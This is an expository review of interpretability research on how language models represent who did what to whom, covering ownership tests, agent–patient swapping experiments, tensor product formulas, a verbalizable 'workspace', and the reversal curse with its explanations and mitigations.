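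In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Alice and Bob are each paired with both food and drinks, so a model can find what Bob prepares only if it has recorded which verb links each person to each item. Qwen3 32B barely did better than chance, and larger models such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B often failed too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct.

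Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. They also improved on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to store two facts at "food", not from the verbs.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that Qwen3 32B used some stored information to answer one kind of question but not another. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the states in Bob's sentence contain information about Alice. Replacing those states changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had no effect when the model had to name the tall character. For that, it used the states in Alice's sentence. Evidence that a model uses a state to answer one question about a fact therefore doesn't show that it uses the same state to answer the converse question.

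### Tests of possession and ownership

Very little of this evidence is about ownership itself. The binding tasks use residence, taste, containment, selling and similar relations. Even "Ann has the key" could mean that she owns it or is only holding it.

One way to test whether models track ownership is to have them choose between possessive pronouns. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed people and models a boy and a girl at opposite ends of a table, each with their own objects nearby. One child was speaking, and the task was to choose between statements such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". People were right 93% of the time, compared with 85.7% for Llama 4 Scout, the best of the seven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

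The prompts for the models also specified who owned what. All seven models did much worse when Dong and colleagues removed this information, but removing the marker that identified the target object in the picture made little difference. Telling the three best models to consider who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object brought them close to human accuracy. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can express known ownership from a speaker's point of view. It doesn't test whether a model can tell which of two things owns the other, because the owner is always a person and the possession is always an object. Dong and colleagues also did not examine the models' hidden states.

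Transfers would be a harder test. In "Ann gives Bo the key", Ann, Bo and the key could all share a tag. The type of word distinguishes the key from the people, but it doesn't show which person is the giver. The model also has to update its record, because Bo now has the key.

Researchers on entity tracking study such updates using objects that move between boxes. According to Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper, Kim and Schuster had found that models can learn to follow these changes, but that models trained only on text don't do so consistently and that performance falls as the situations become more complex.

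*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a way to test what a model represents at the end of a text about objects moved between boxes. One set of 100 probes tests for the final location of every object, and another tests only for the contents of the box in the question. Similar probes could test whether a model updates everyone's possessions after a gift or computes only those needed to answer the question.

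However, handing someone an object doesn't always make them its owner. If Ann lends Bo the key, Bo has it but Ann still owns it. A single tag linking the key to one person can't represent both facts, so the model would need something like the grid, with separate places for who has the key and who owns it.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that represents ownership explicitly. It stores the probability that each person owns each object, and keeps separate rules about what it may do with the object. For example, if it assigns a 75% probability to Alexis owning a wallet and has a rule against throwing away people's belongings, it calculates a 75% probability that throwing away the wallet is forbidden. It can also infer ownership from prohibitions. If someone tells it not to throw an object away, it raises the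 probability that the object has an owner.

The robot learns who owns what, but its designers decided how to represent ownership, so its representation is not evidence about what networks learn by themselves. The design also fixes the direction of ownership, because every link connects an object to a person. It therefore cannot represent one company owning another.

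## What happens when agent and patient are swapped inside the model

A probe can show that a model's hidden state marks the doctor as the agent in "The doctor treated the lawyer", but testing whether the model relies on that mark requires an intervention. If the model does rely on it, changing the mark should make the model answer as if the lawyer had treated the doctor.

An edit that swaps agent and patient needs controls, because it may fail if it is too weak or in the wrong place, and it may succeed for the wrong reason. For example, an edit that makes the word "lawyer" more likely will lead the model to name the lawyer regardless of who treated whom.

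Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. McCoy and colleagues moved words from one role to another inside a language model and usually got the output they predicted. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, pushed hidden states towards one role or the other, but this affected binding no more than control pushes did. Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement.

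### Replacing hidden states with a formula

McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER, which tests whether a network's hidden states behave like tensor products (sums of word–role pairs):

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object, and assign one to each word.
2. They fit a formula that turns these word–role pairs into a vector as close as possible to the network's real hidden state.
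3. They put the formula's vector in place of the real state and check whether the output is still correct.

The last step is important because a vector could be very close to the real state but lack the small part that carries direction.

The choice of roles is a hypothesis that can be wrong. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, a formula that based each letter's role on its position from both ends preserved at least 99.98% of the outputs, while one that gave every letter the same role did very badly.

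The researchers then applied the method to seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. They used the hidden state at the full stop of sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", where any of 80 nouns could be the subject or the object. For each model, they trained a new network to reconstruct the sentence from this state. Each network reconstructed every test sentence correctly, both from the model's own state and from the formula's vectors. The state at the full stop therefore distinguishes "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain".

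However, a new network did the reconstructing, so this does not show that the language models use the information. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They replaced its hidden states at every layer, for every token that could differ between prompts, and let the model itself produce the answer. The six tasks included arithmetic, predicting the output of computer code and turning active sentences into passive ones. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the model's normal accuracy. They tested only one model this way because the experiments took over 3,000 hours of GPU time.

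The best formula included every earlier word in each token's vector. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" also included "spy" as the subject. Formulas that included only the token's own word did worse, which suggests that the model records the subject again at later tokens.

A close match shows that the chosen roles are sufficient, but the formula may include distinctions that the network doesn't make. For example, if a network encodes position only from the left, a formula that includes position from both ends can still match it, because the extra information can go unused.

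### Moving a word to another role

A tensor product representation is a sum of vectors, so researchers can edit one part without changing the rest. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the economists were polite.

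One study tested 31 types of edit, some of which changed a word while others changed a word's role. On average, the model gave the predicted output 90.3% of the time. When the model had to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a whole relative clause worked 96%.

The closest experiment to swapping agent and patient exchanged two numbers in an arithmetic expression, which worked 98% of the time. The role edits described for sentences move modifiers and leave the nouns where they are. Another experiment replaced one noun with another in the model's states at full stops, but this brings a new person into the sentence instead of reversing who did what. These results make it plausible that exchanging the spy and the poet would also work, but they do not demonstrate it.

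One concern is that the edits might only change a word's place in the order. Consider two sentences in which "popular" is the fifth word:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognised the librarian."
- "The dancer recognised the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to just before "librarian" makes it the eighth word in both sentences. Grammatically, though, it moves to the object in one sentence and away from the object in the other. If the edits changed only the order, the vector for either sentence would also work on the other. Across eight such comparisons, edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on the type of sentence they were designed for, but only 0% to 61% on the other type. The model's encoding therefore depends on grammatical structure as well as order.

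Editing the state at a word's own token was almost enough to replace that word with another. But moving a word to a new role worked much less well when the researchers edited only its own token than when they edited the later tokens too.

### Combinations the formula had not seen

McCoy and colleagues checked whether the networks have an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "spy as subject". They withheld some combinations when they fitted the formula, then tested it on sentences that contained them.

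If the combinations had nothing in common, the best strategy would be to guess which leftover word belonged in which leftover place. With n unseen combinations, this succeeds 1/n! of the time, or half the time for two and a sixth of the time for three. In validation data with two unseen combinations, the formula was right 100% of the time on all three sentence tasks and 43% of the time on arithmetic.

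The researchers withheld these combinations only from the formula, so GPT-OSS may have seen them in training. A model could have a regular code for the combinations it learned in training and still fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network trained only on examples of people owning robots might have similar trouble with a robot that owns something.

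### Rebuilding activation patches

Activation patching normally requires running a model on two texts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) showed that a tensor product formula can replace one of the runs.

In one of Zhang and McCoy's texts, an actor will see a student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". The other text has a linguist in place of the actor. They took the model's real state from the linguist text, subtracted the vector for "linguist as subject" and added the one for "actor as subject". They then replaced the state from the actor text with the result.

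The effects of calculated patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at above 0.999 across every layer and token of OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, so the formula captured almost everything that made the patches work.

The model can answer correctly without representing who saw whom, because the question mentions the student and the text contains only one other person. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the active wording of the text and the passive wording of the question share a code. A better test would add that the student will see a chef, so that the model has to choose between the person who sees the student and the person the student sees.

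### Subjects and agents

The roles in these formulas are grammatical positions. In "The spy helped the poet", the spy is the subject and the agent. In "The poet was helped by the spy", the poet is the subject but the spy is still the agent. The intrinsic view requires a code that marks the spy the same way in both sentences.

The GPT-OSS experiments cannot show whether the model has such a code, because every input sentence had an active main clause. GPT-OSS turned active sentences into passive ones correctly 94% of the time, but it could have done so by rearranging the words according to grammatical rules.

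The experiments on full stops included some passive sentences and other complex ones. For these, a formula based on word position fitted all seven models better than one based on grammatical roles, even when the new network had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the original sentence. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the state at the full stop mainly stores word order. They did not try a formula whose roles were agent and patient.

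*Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) describes a network in which voice and role are hard to separate. Changing one unit in its compressed representation made the network confuse subjects that act with subjects that something happens to. That unit also distinguished active sentences from passive ones.

Dawlah and colleagues designed their sentences to separate role from word order. Each family has four sentences, in which one person is the agent twice and the patient twice, and comes first once in each role. In their worked example, they followed each sentence with the question "Who treated someone?" and recorded how likely the model was to answer "doctor" or "lawyer":

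| Sentence | Role of the doctor | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 99.4% | 0.02% | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 99.5% | 0.02% | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

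The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so they are positive when the model assigns the doctor the higher probability. The sign is correct in all four cases.

The full set had 600 families, with three pairs of people and four types of construction. The researchers used it to test Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the sentence correctly classified whether a given person was the agent 98% to 99% of the time.

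This is better evidence of a shared code than the patching result. If the state contained only one number for whether the doctor came first and another for whether the sentence was active, no weighted sum of the two could classify all four sentences in the table correctly, because being mentioned first makes the doctor the agent in an active sentence and the patient in a passive one. The state must therefore contain something that combines order and voice. However, the probe was trained and tested on the same constructions. When Denning and colleagues held out whole constructions, their classifier did little better than chance.

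### The part of the state that translates into words

Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether roles are also present in a small part of the hidden state called the workspace. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic identified the workspace in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and use to reason deliberately.

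To find the workspace, researchers estimate a direction in the hidden state for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the state along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token. The workspace is the part of the state that a few of these directions can reproduce, so researchers can read it as a list of words. It accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variation in hidden states, but swapping concepts in it strongly affected the model's answers in the original study.

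A list such as "doctor, treat, lawyer" doesn't show who treated whom, and neither does a plain sum of word vectors. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also links concepts to roles.

Dawlah and colleagues trained separate probes on the workspace, on the rest of the state and on a random part of the state. The random part had as many dimensions as the workspace, because a probe with less to work with would be expected to do worse. The table shows how often each probe identified the role correctly at the end of the sentence, where chance is 50%:

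| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace carried slightly less information about roles than a random part of the same size. More flexible probes did not change this. A tool that only lists a model's active concepts may therefore be unable to distinguish "A acts on B" from "B acts on A".

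The high scores in the table come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy for the full state at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, well below chance. At the person's own token, accuracy was 59% to 64% for the full state and 51% to 52% for the workspace. They attribute the below-chance result to the probe's set-up, because it affected every part of the state.

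A tensor product could produce the same failure. If a and p are the vectors for agent and patient, swapping a doctor and a nurse between these roles changes the state by (doctor − nurse) ⊗ (a − p). For a driver and a passenger, the change is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (a − p). The factor (a − p) is the same in both, but a probe trained on one pair also learns the factor that depends on the people. If doctor − nurse is (1, 2) and driver − passenger is (−2, −1), their dot product is −4, so the probe would reverse the roles of the driver and the passenger. A network could therefore encode roles the same way for every pair and still fail this test.

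### Pushing the state towards one role

Dawlah and colleagues then tested whether they could change the roles. They calculated which small change to the hidden state at a person's token would most increase the model's tendency to name that person as the agent. They scaled up this change and either added it to the hidden state or subtracted it, in a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model.

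In Gemma 3 12B, pushing towards agent raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing towards patient lowered them by 0.99. A random push of the same size changed them by only 0.01. Gemma 3 27B also responded in both directions, but Qwen3.6 27B did not.

These pushes changed what the model reported, but they might have done so just by making "doctor" a more likely answer. The binding score tests whether the effect depends on the doctor's role in the sentence. In the worked example, the log-odds average 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The score is the average amount by which the two pushes shrink this gap. The example gives only the readings without a push, so suppose that the pushes had one of these effects:

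- Each push moves all four readings by the same amount. The gap stays at 10.25, so the binding score is 0.
- The push towards agent raises only the patient readings, by 3, and the push towards patient lowers only the agent readings, by 3. The gap is 7.25 both times, so the binding score is 3.

The real pushes scored no better than control pushes in any of the three models. With the strongest push in Gemma 3 27B, the average score was −0.18, compared with −0.22 when the direction was calculated for someone who was not in the sentence, such as a chef.

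A binding score of 0 is weak evidence that the model does not use the pushed direction to assign roles. Suppose a readout gives a score of 2 when the doctor is the agent and −2 when the doctor is the patient, and both scores depend on the state's position along a single role direction. A push that adds 1 to each produces 3 and −1. The gap is still 4, so the binding score is 0, even though the push acts on the direction the readout uses. The binding score is positive only if the effect of a push depends on the role the person already has.

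The edits may also have been too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues replaced one person with another in the workspace. This should have raised the new person's probability by at least 5 percentage points, but it rose by less than half a point in every model. They acknowledge that this limits what the failed edits can show.

### Removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active workspace directions from the state, then asked the models some questions about roles and others about which person matched a description of a profession. If the workspace matters specifically for binding, removing these directions should harm the answers about roles more.

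In Gemma 3 27B, removing the directions at the person's token reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on professions stayed at 92%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Two other versions of the method for finding the workspace gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence did not reduce accuracy.

In Qwen3.6 27B, accuracy on roles fell only from 79% to 77%. Dawlah and colleagues also count Gemma 3 12B as showing no damage specific to binding, but its result is better described as unclear. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74% at the person's token, and its accuracy on professions fell too. The role and profession questions also differed too much in initial difficulty for a fair comparison.

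Gemma 3 27B is therefore the only clear exception, and the reason is unknown. It is larger than Gemma 3 12B and is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions. Its workspace may contribute to binding in a form the probes could not detect.

### Why the edits had different effects

McCoy et al. and Dawlah et al. both found that the hidden state at the end of a sentence, before the model has read any question, contains enough information to recover who did what to whom. The weak result for the workspace does not conflict with the success of DISCOVER, because DISCOVER approximates the whole state and could be using information from outside the workspace.

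The edits differed mainly in how much of the model they changed. To move a word to another role, McCoy and colleagues edited every affected token at every layer, and they found that editing only the word's own token was much less effective. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single token at a single layer. If the model also records roles at later tokens, those records could have corrected or outweighed that edit.

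The edits also differed. DISCOVER removes a particular word from its old role and adds it to a new one, whereas the pushes added the same vector regardless of the person's role. The studies used different models, and McCoy and colleagues moved modifiers rather than the people involved in the event.

Dawlah and colleagues suggest a follow-up closer to a true swap, in which researchers would copy the hidden state from a sentence with the opposite roles. For example, the state from "The lawyer treated the doctor" would replace the one from "The doctor treated the lawyer". If the model then named the lawyer when asked who treated someone, researchers could also ask it who received the treatment.

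## Why facts learned in one order fail in the other

The experiments on swapping agent and patient used facts given in the model's prompt. The order of words in the training text matters much more for facts stored in the weights. A model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This failure, called the reversal curse, is some of the strongest evidence for the use view. However, the model is failing to retrieve the fact from the second name, which is different from confusing the parent with the child.

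### Invented people and celebrity parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) discovered the problem using facts about invented people, which the models could not have seen in training. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, another thirty always with the description first, and another thirty in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order.

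The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right answer to questions it had not seen in training:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When a question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of weaker learning behind the zeros. Smaller GPT-3 models and a Llama model failed in the same way, as did a model trained on a larger set of 40,000 sentences.

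Berglund and colleagues also trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models later answered more than 80% of those questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% when it gave the answer first.

Berglund and colleagues tested for the same effect in real knowledge by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each question.

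The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which orders GPT-4 had seen in training. It also used pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which exaggerates the gap. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

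*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. It attributes this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to account for most mentions while most items are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in the other order.

### Tracing an answer back to its training text

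Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how much adding a text to the training data would change the probability of a particular answer, without retraining the model. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the texts estimated to raise the probability of "George Washington" the most consistently mentioned the office before the name.

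The researchers then wrote texts about an imaginary country and measured their influence on the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded versions kept their influence as long as the name came after the other information, but putting the name first sharply reduced it. The remaining influence did not change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it must have come from the name itself and not from the information about who was president.

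The same pattern appeared in translation. One test used a 52-billion-parameter model translating English into Mandarin. A text that put each English sentence before its translation had an influence score of 0.116. When every pair was reversed, the score fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

The two methods support each other because they have different weaknesses. Influence functions describe small changes around a model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that a model could still learn to generalise across word orders through processes that the method doesn't capture. Berglund and colleagues avoided this weakness by training models and testing them, but they used far less text than a model sees in its main training.

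### A lookup that works one way

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued soon after the discovery that the result was unsurprising, because a transformer stores a fact like an entry in a lookup table. Besides attention heads, each layer contains neurons, units that detect a pattern in the hidden state and add information to it. In Nanda's account, a model completes "Tom Cruise's mother is" roughly as follows:

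1. An early attention head copies information about "Tom" to the token "Cruise".
2. A neuron becomes active when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
3. The neuron adds information that makes "Mary" a likely output, along with information that "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" should follow.
4. Later attention heads carry the information about "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the tokens where the model needs it.

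Training on a sentence such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" strengthens the weights that lead from his name to hers. Answering the reverse question, who her son is, uses different weights, because it needs a neuron that detects "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and makes "Tom" more likely. Detecting a name and producing it are separate tasks, and a model that can both detect and produce "Tom Cruise" still lacks the link from his mother to him.

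A small example shows why training leaves the reverse link unchanged. Suppose a model knows only four names, Ann, Ben, Rex and Fido. It has one score for each pair of a name it has read and a name it might predict. All scores start at 0, so it gives each name a 25% probability of coming next.

Training on "Ann owns Rex" raises the score for Rex after Ann in proportion to how far its probability is below 100%. It lowers the other scores after Ann in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 4, the score for Rex rises by 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the other three each fall by 4 × 0.25 = 1. The probability of Rex after Ann is now e³ ÷ (e³ + 3e⁻¹), or about 95%. The scores after Rex haven't changed, so the probability of Ann after Rex is still 25%.

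Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. They represent the converse relation by the negative of the original relation's vector, as TransE can, so the model has the right connection between "husband" and "wife" from the start. Even so, after training on facts in one order only, it gives every candidate answer to the reverse question the same score. A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob therefore cannot identify Bob's wife.

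Grosse and colleagues propose a related explanation for deeper models. A transformer processes its input from the lowest layers upwards and has to work out the details of its prediction in the top layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" therefore changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers represent the presidency. To answer "Who was the first President?", the model instead needs to represent the presidency in its lower layers and Washington in its upper ones.

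These arguments explain why a training step on a fact in one order doesn't teach the other order, but a model could in principle learn to store facts in both directions. Ordinary text often states the same fact in both orders, so a model that learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B". Berglund and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure to learn this pattern, and they acknowledge that their sketch of the mechanism doesn't rule out learning it.

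Nanda could not see a reasonable way to implement the symmetry. However, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report a model design that overcomes the curse without augmenting the training data or letting tokens attend to later ones. This suggests that the obstacle is how current models learn concepts, and that a model can learn reversal while reading text from left to right.

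### Understanding a converse and recalling a fact

If a model learns "A is the father of B" but can't answer a question about B, it may not have learned how "father" and "son" are related, or it may have learned this but be unable to retrieve the fact starting from B. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (January 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

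They trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on invented people, so they controlled every sentence the models saw. The training groups included both sides of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test groups, the models saw only one side. Zhu and colleagues then asked questions that varied the relation and the order of the names independently:

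| Question after learning "A is the father of B" | Answer | Needs the converse relation | Names in the trained order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | No | Yes |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | No |
| B is the son of who? | A | Yes | No |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the second, although they had never seen the word "son" applied to those people. They correctly answered at most about 50% of questions like the third, which repeat the relation from training. Accuracy was much lower when the names came in the untrained order, whether or not the question required the converse relation.

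The models were also much worse at answering questions about friendship in the reverse order, even though "friend of" is its own converse and there is no second relation to misunderstand. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the curse comes mainly from a bias towards the trained order and that the models do understand converses. The curse is therefore not tied to the direction of the relation. Because of this bias, a model that learned only "Rex belongs to Ann" should be better at naming Rex's owner than at naming what Ann owns, and learning only "Ann owns Rex" should have the opposite effect.

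The result favours the use view for facts stored in weights, since the same fact is easier or harder to retrieve depending on how the training text stated it. It also fits one part of the intrinsic view, because the models learned a connection between relations and their converses that carried over to new people. However, they did not store each fact in a form they could retrieve from either name.

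The experiment uses only template sentences about a few family relations, friendship and jobs. The models also answered converse questions less accurately as the number of people grew. With 200,000 training groups, accuracy fell below 5%, even when the names appeared in the trained order. Deeper models did better, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of capacity for so many names. They did not test whether order bias explains reversal failures in models trained on ordinary text.

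### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Other ways of training can weaken the curse. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Masked diffusion models also train differently. They learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a text, using the words on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. When Zhu and colleagues trained one on facts about their invented people, it did about equally well in both orders.

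Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that learning to predict in both directions only partly explains why these models avoid the curse. If training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to recover A from a B that comes after the blank. In the reverse question, "B is" followed by a blank, B comes before the blank. A full explanation must also show how learning transfers from the first arrangement to the second.

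In their analysis of a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is the product of two numbers:

contribution = attention from the blank to B × stored evidence for A given B

B's stored evidence is the same wherever B appears, because the usual methods for encoding relative position affect only how much information attention collects from a token. Suppose the blank gives B an attention weight of 0.5 in the trained arrangement and 0.3 in the reverse one. If training raises the stored evidence from 0 to 4, B's contribution rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the trained arrangement and to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in the reverse one, which the model was never trained on.

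Next-token training on "A is B" can't teach a model to recall A from B, because it raises only the probability of B given A, which is separate from the probability of A given B. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), even models that learn to answer in both directions seem to store each fact as two entries, one for each direction.

The explanation also requires the blank to attend to B in the reverse arrangement. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. With a standard method of encoding position, the correlation is at least 0.337 when B is the same distance from the blank in both arrangements, for distances up to 50 tokens. Tests on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, showed patterns consistent with the theory, though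 Jeon and colleagues do not claim that real models satisfy its assumptions.

Masked training does not always enable a model to recall facts in reverse. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) converted ordinary Qwen3 models into masked diffusion models and trained them on facts that led from a child to a parent. Even when trained to predict masked tokens in any order, the larger model answered only about 2% of open questions from parent to child. Perhaps this result differs from Zhu and colleagues' because the Qwen3 models had already learned to predict from left to right, but Seo and Lim did not test this.

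### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Models reverse a fact much more reliably when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it an invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time. Reverse answers were almost never correct when the same kind of fact was stored in the weights.

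Nanda attributes the difference to attention. If the prompt says that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, an attention head can find "Tom Cruise" in the earlier sentence and copy it to the output. The model doesn't need a stored link from her name to his, and the same procedure works for any pair of names. In the binding experiments on people and their possessions, models could also retrieve either member of a pair in a text from the other, though they may use a different mechanism for each direction.

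Small models can fail even when the prompt states the fact. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, used prompts such as "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is", where the answer is Michael. GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to John, the name at the end of the first sentence. Mistral 7B, a larger and newer model, gave a higher probability to Michael.

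Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also trained a network that compresses each sentence into a single vector, which it uses to predict later sentences. Models of this type and matching GPT-2 models had about 85 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. When trained on 12 million tokens of text, the sentence-based network gave the wrong name about 12 times the probability of the right one. As the training text grew to 50 million tokens, this ratio fell to about 3. For GPT-2, the ratio rose up to 30 million tokens and then fell only slightly.

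The researchers suggest that GPT-2 copies the name from the corresponding place in the earlier sentence, and that a vector for the whole sentence makes this copying less likely. Their network reduced the error in these tests but never came to rate the right name as more likely than the wrong one.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that models learn from examples how to reverse a fact given in the prompt. Their models completed texts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", about people who were absent from training. Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training groups. With 10,000 groups, it was 14% when the training text described each group in only one way, but 95% when it included ten versions of each description with different combinations of wordings. An ordinary GPT-2 model scored 6% before any extra training and 99% after training on 50,000 groups.

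These scores may overstate what the models understood. With only two people in the prompt, a model can succeed by choosing the person the second sentence doesn't mention. A question about a family with several fathers and sons would make that strategy less useful.

### Questions without a valid reverse

"B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because the description fits only one person. "Rex is a dog" only puts Rex in a category, so a model should not have learned that "a dog is Rex". Jeon and colleagues therefore limit the problem to reverse questions whose answers follow from the original fact.

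A valid reverse question about an asymmetric relation must use the converse relation. For example, a model trained on "smoking causes cancer" should be tested on whether it learned that cancer is caused by smoking. But "What causes cancer?" has many correct answers, so a model that answers "asbestos" may still have learned about smoking.

Family relations also complicate these tests. Tom Cruise has one mother, but she could have several children. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times for a parent's child, partly because it might name a sibling. In Zhu and colleagues' invented data, every father has a son and every uncle has a niece, so the models could learn that "A is the father of B" implies "B is the son of A". This doesn't undermine the comparison between word orders, but the same questions would be unfair to a model trained on ordinary text, where fathers also have daughters.

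### Recall and recognition in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions they had checked for a single correct answer in each direction. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models when the study appeared that February. The researchers first tested whether a model could supply each fact when shown the passage that led up to it. They then asked, without the passage, about the facts the model had supplied.

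GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question followed the order in the article and 74% when it reversed the order. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were also worse at reverse questions. The 9-point gap is far smaller than in the experiments with invented people. However, training data for large models probably include many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so this result does not show that the models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

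In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. But a one-way lookup could produce the same result. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played.

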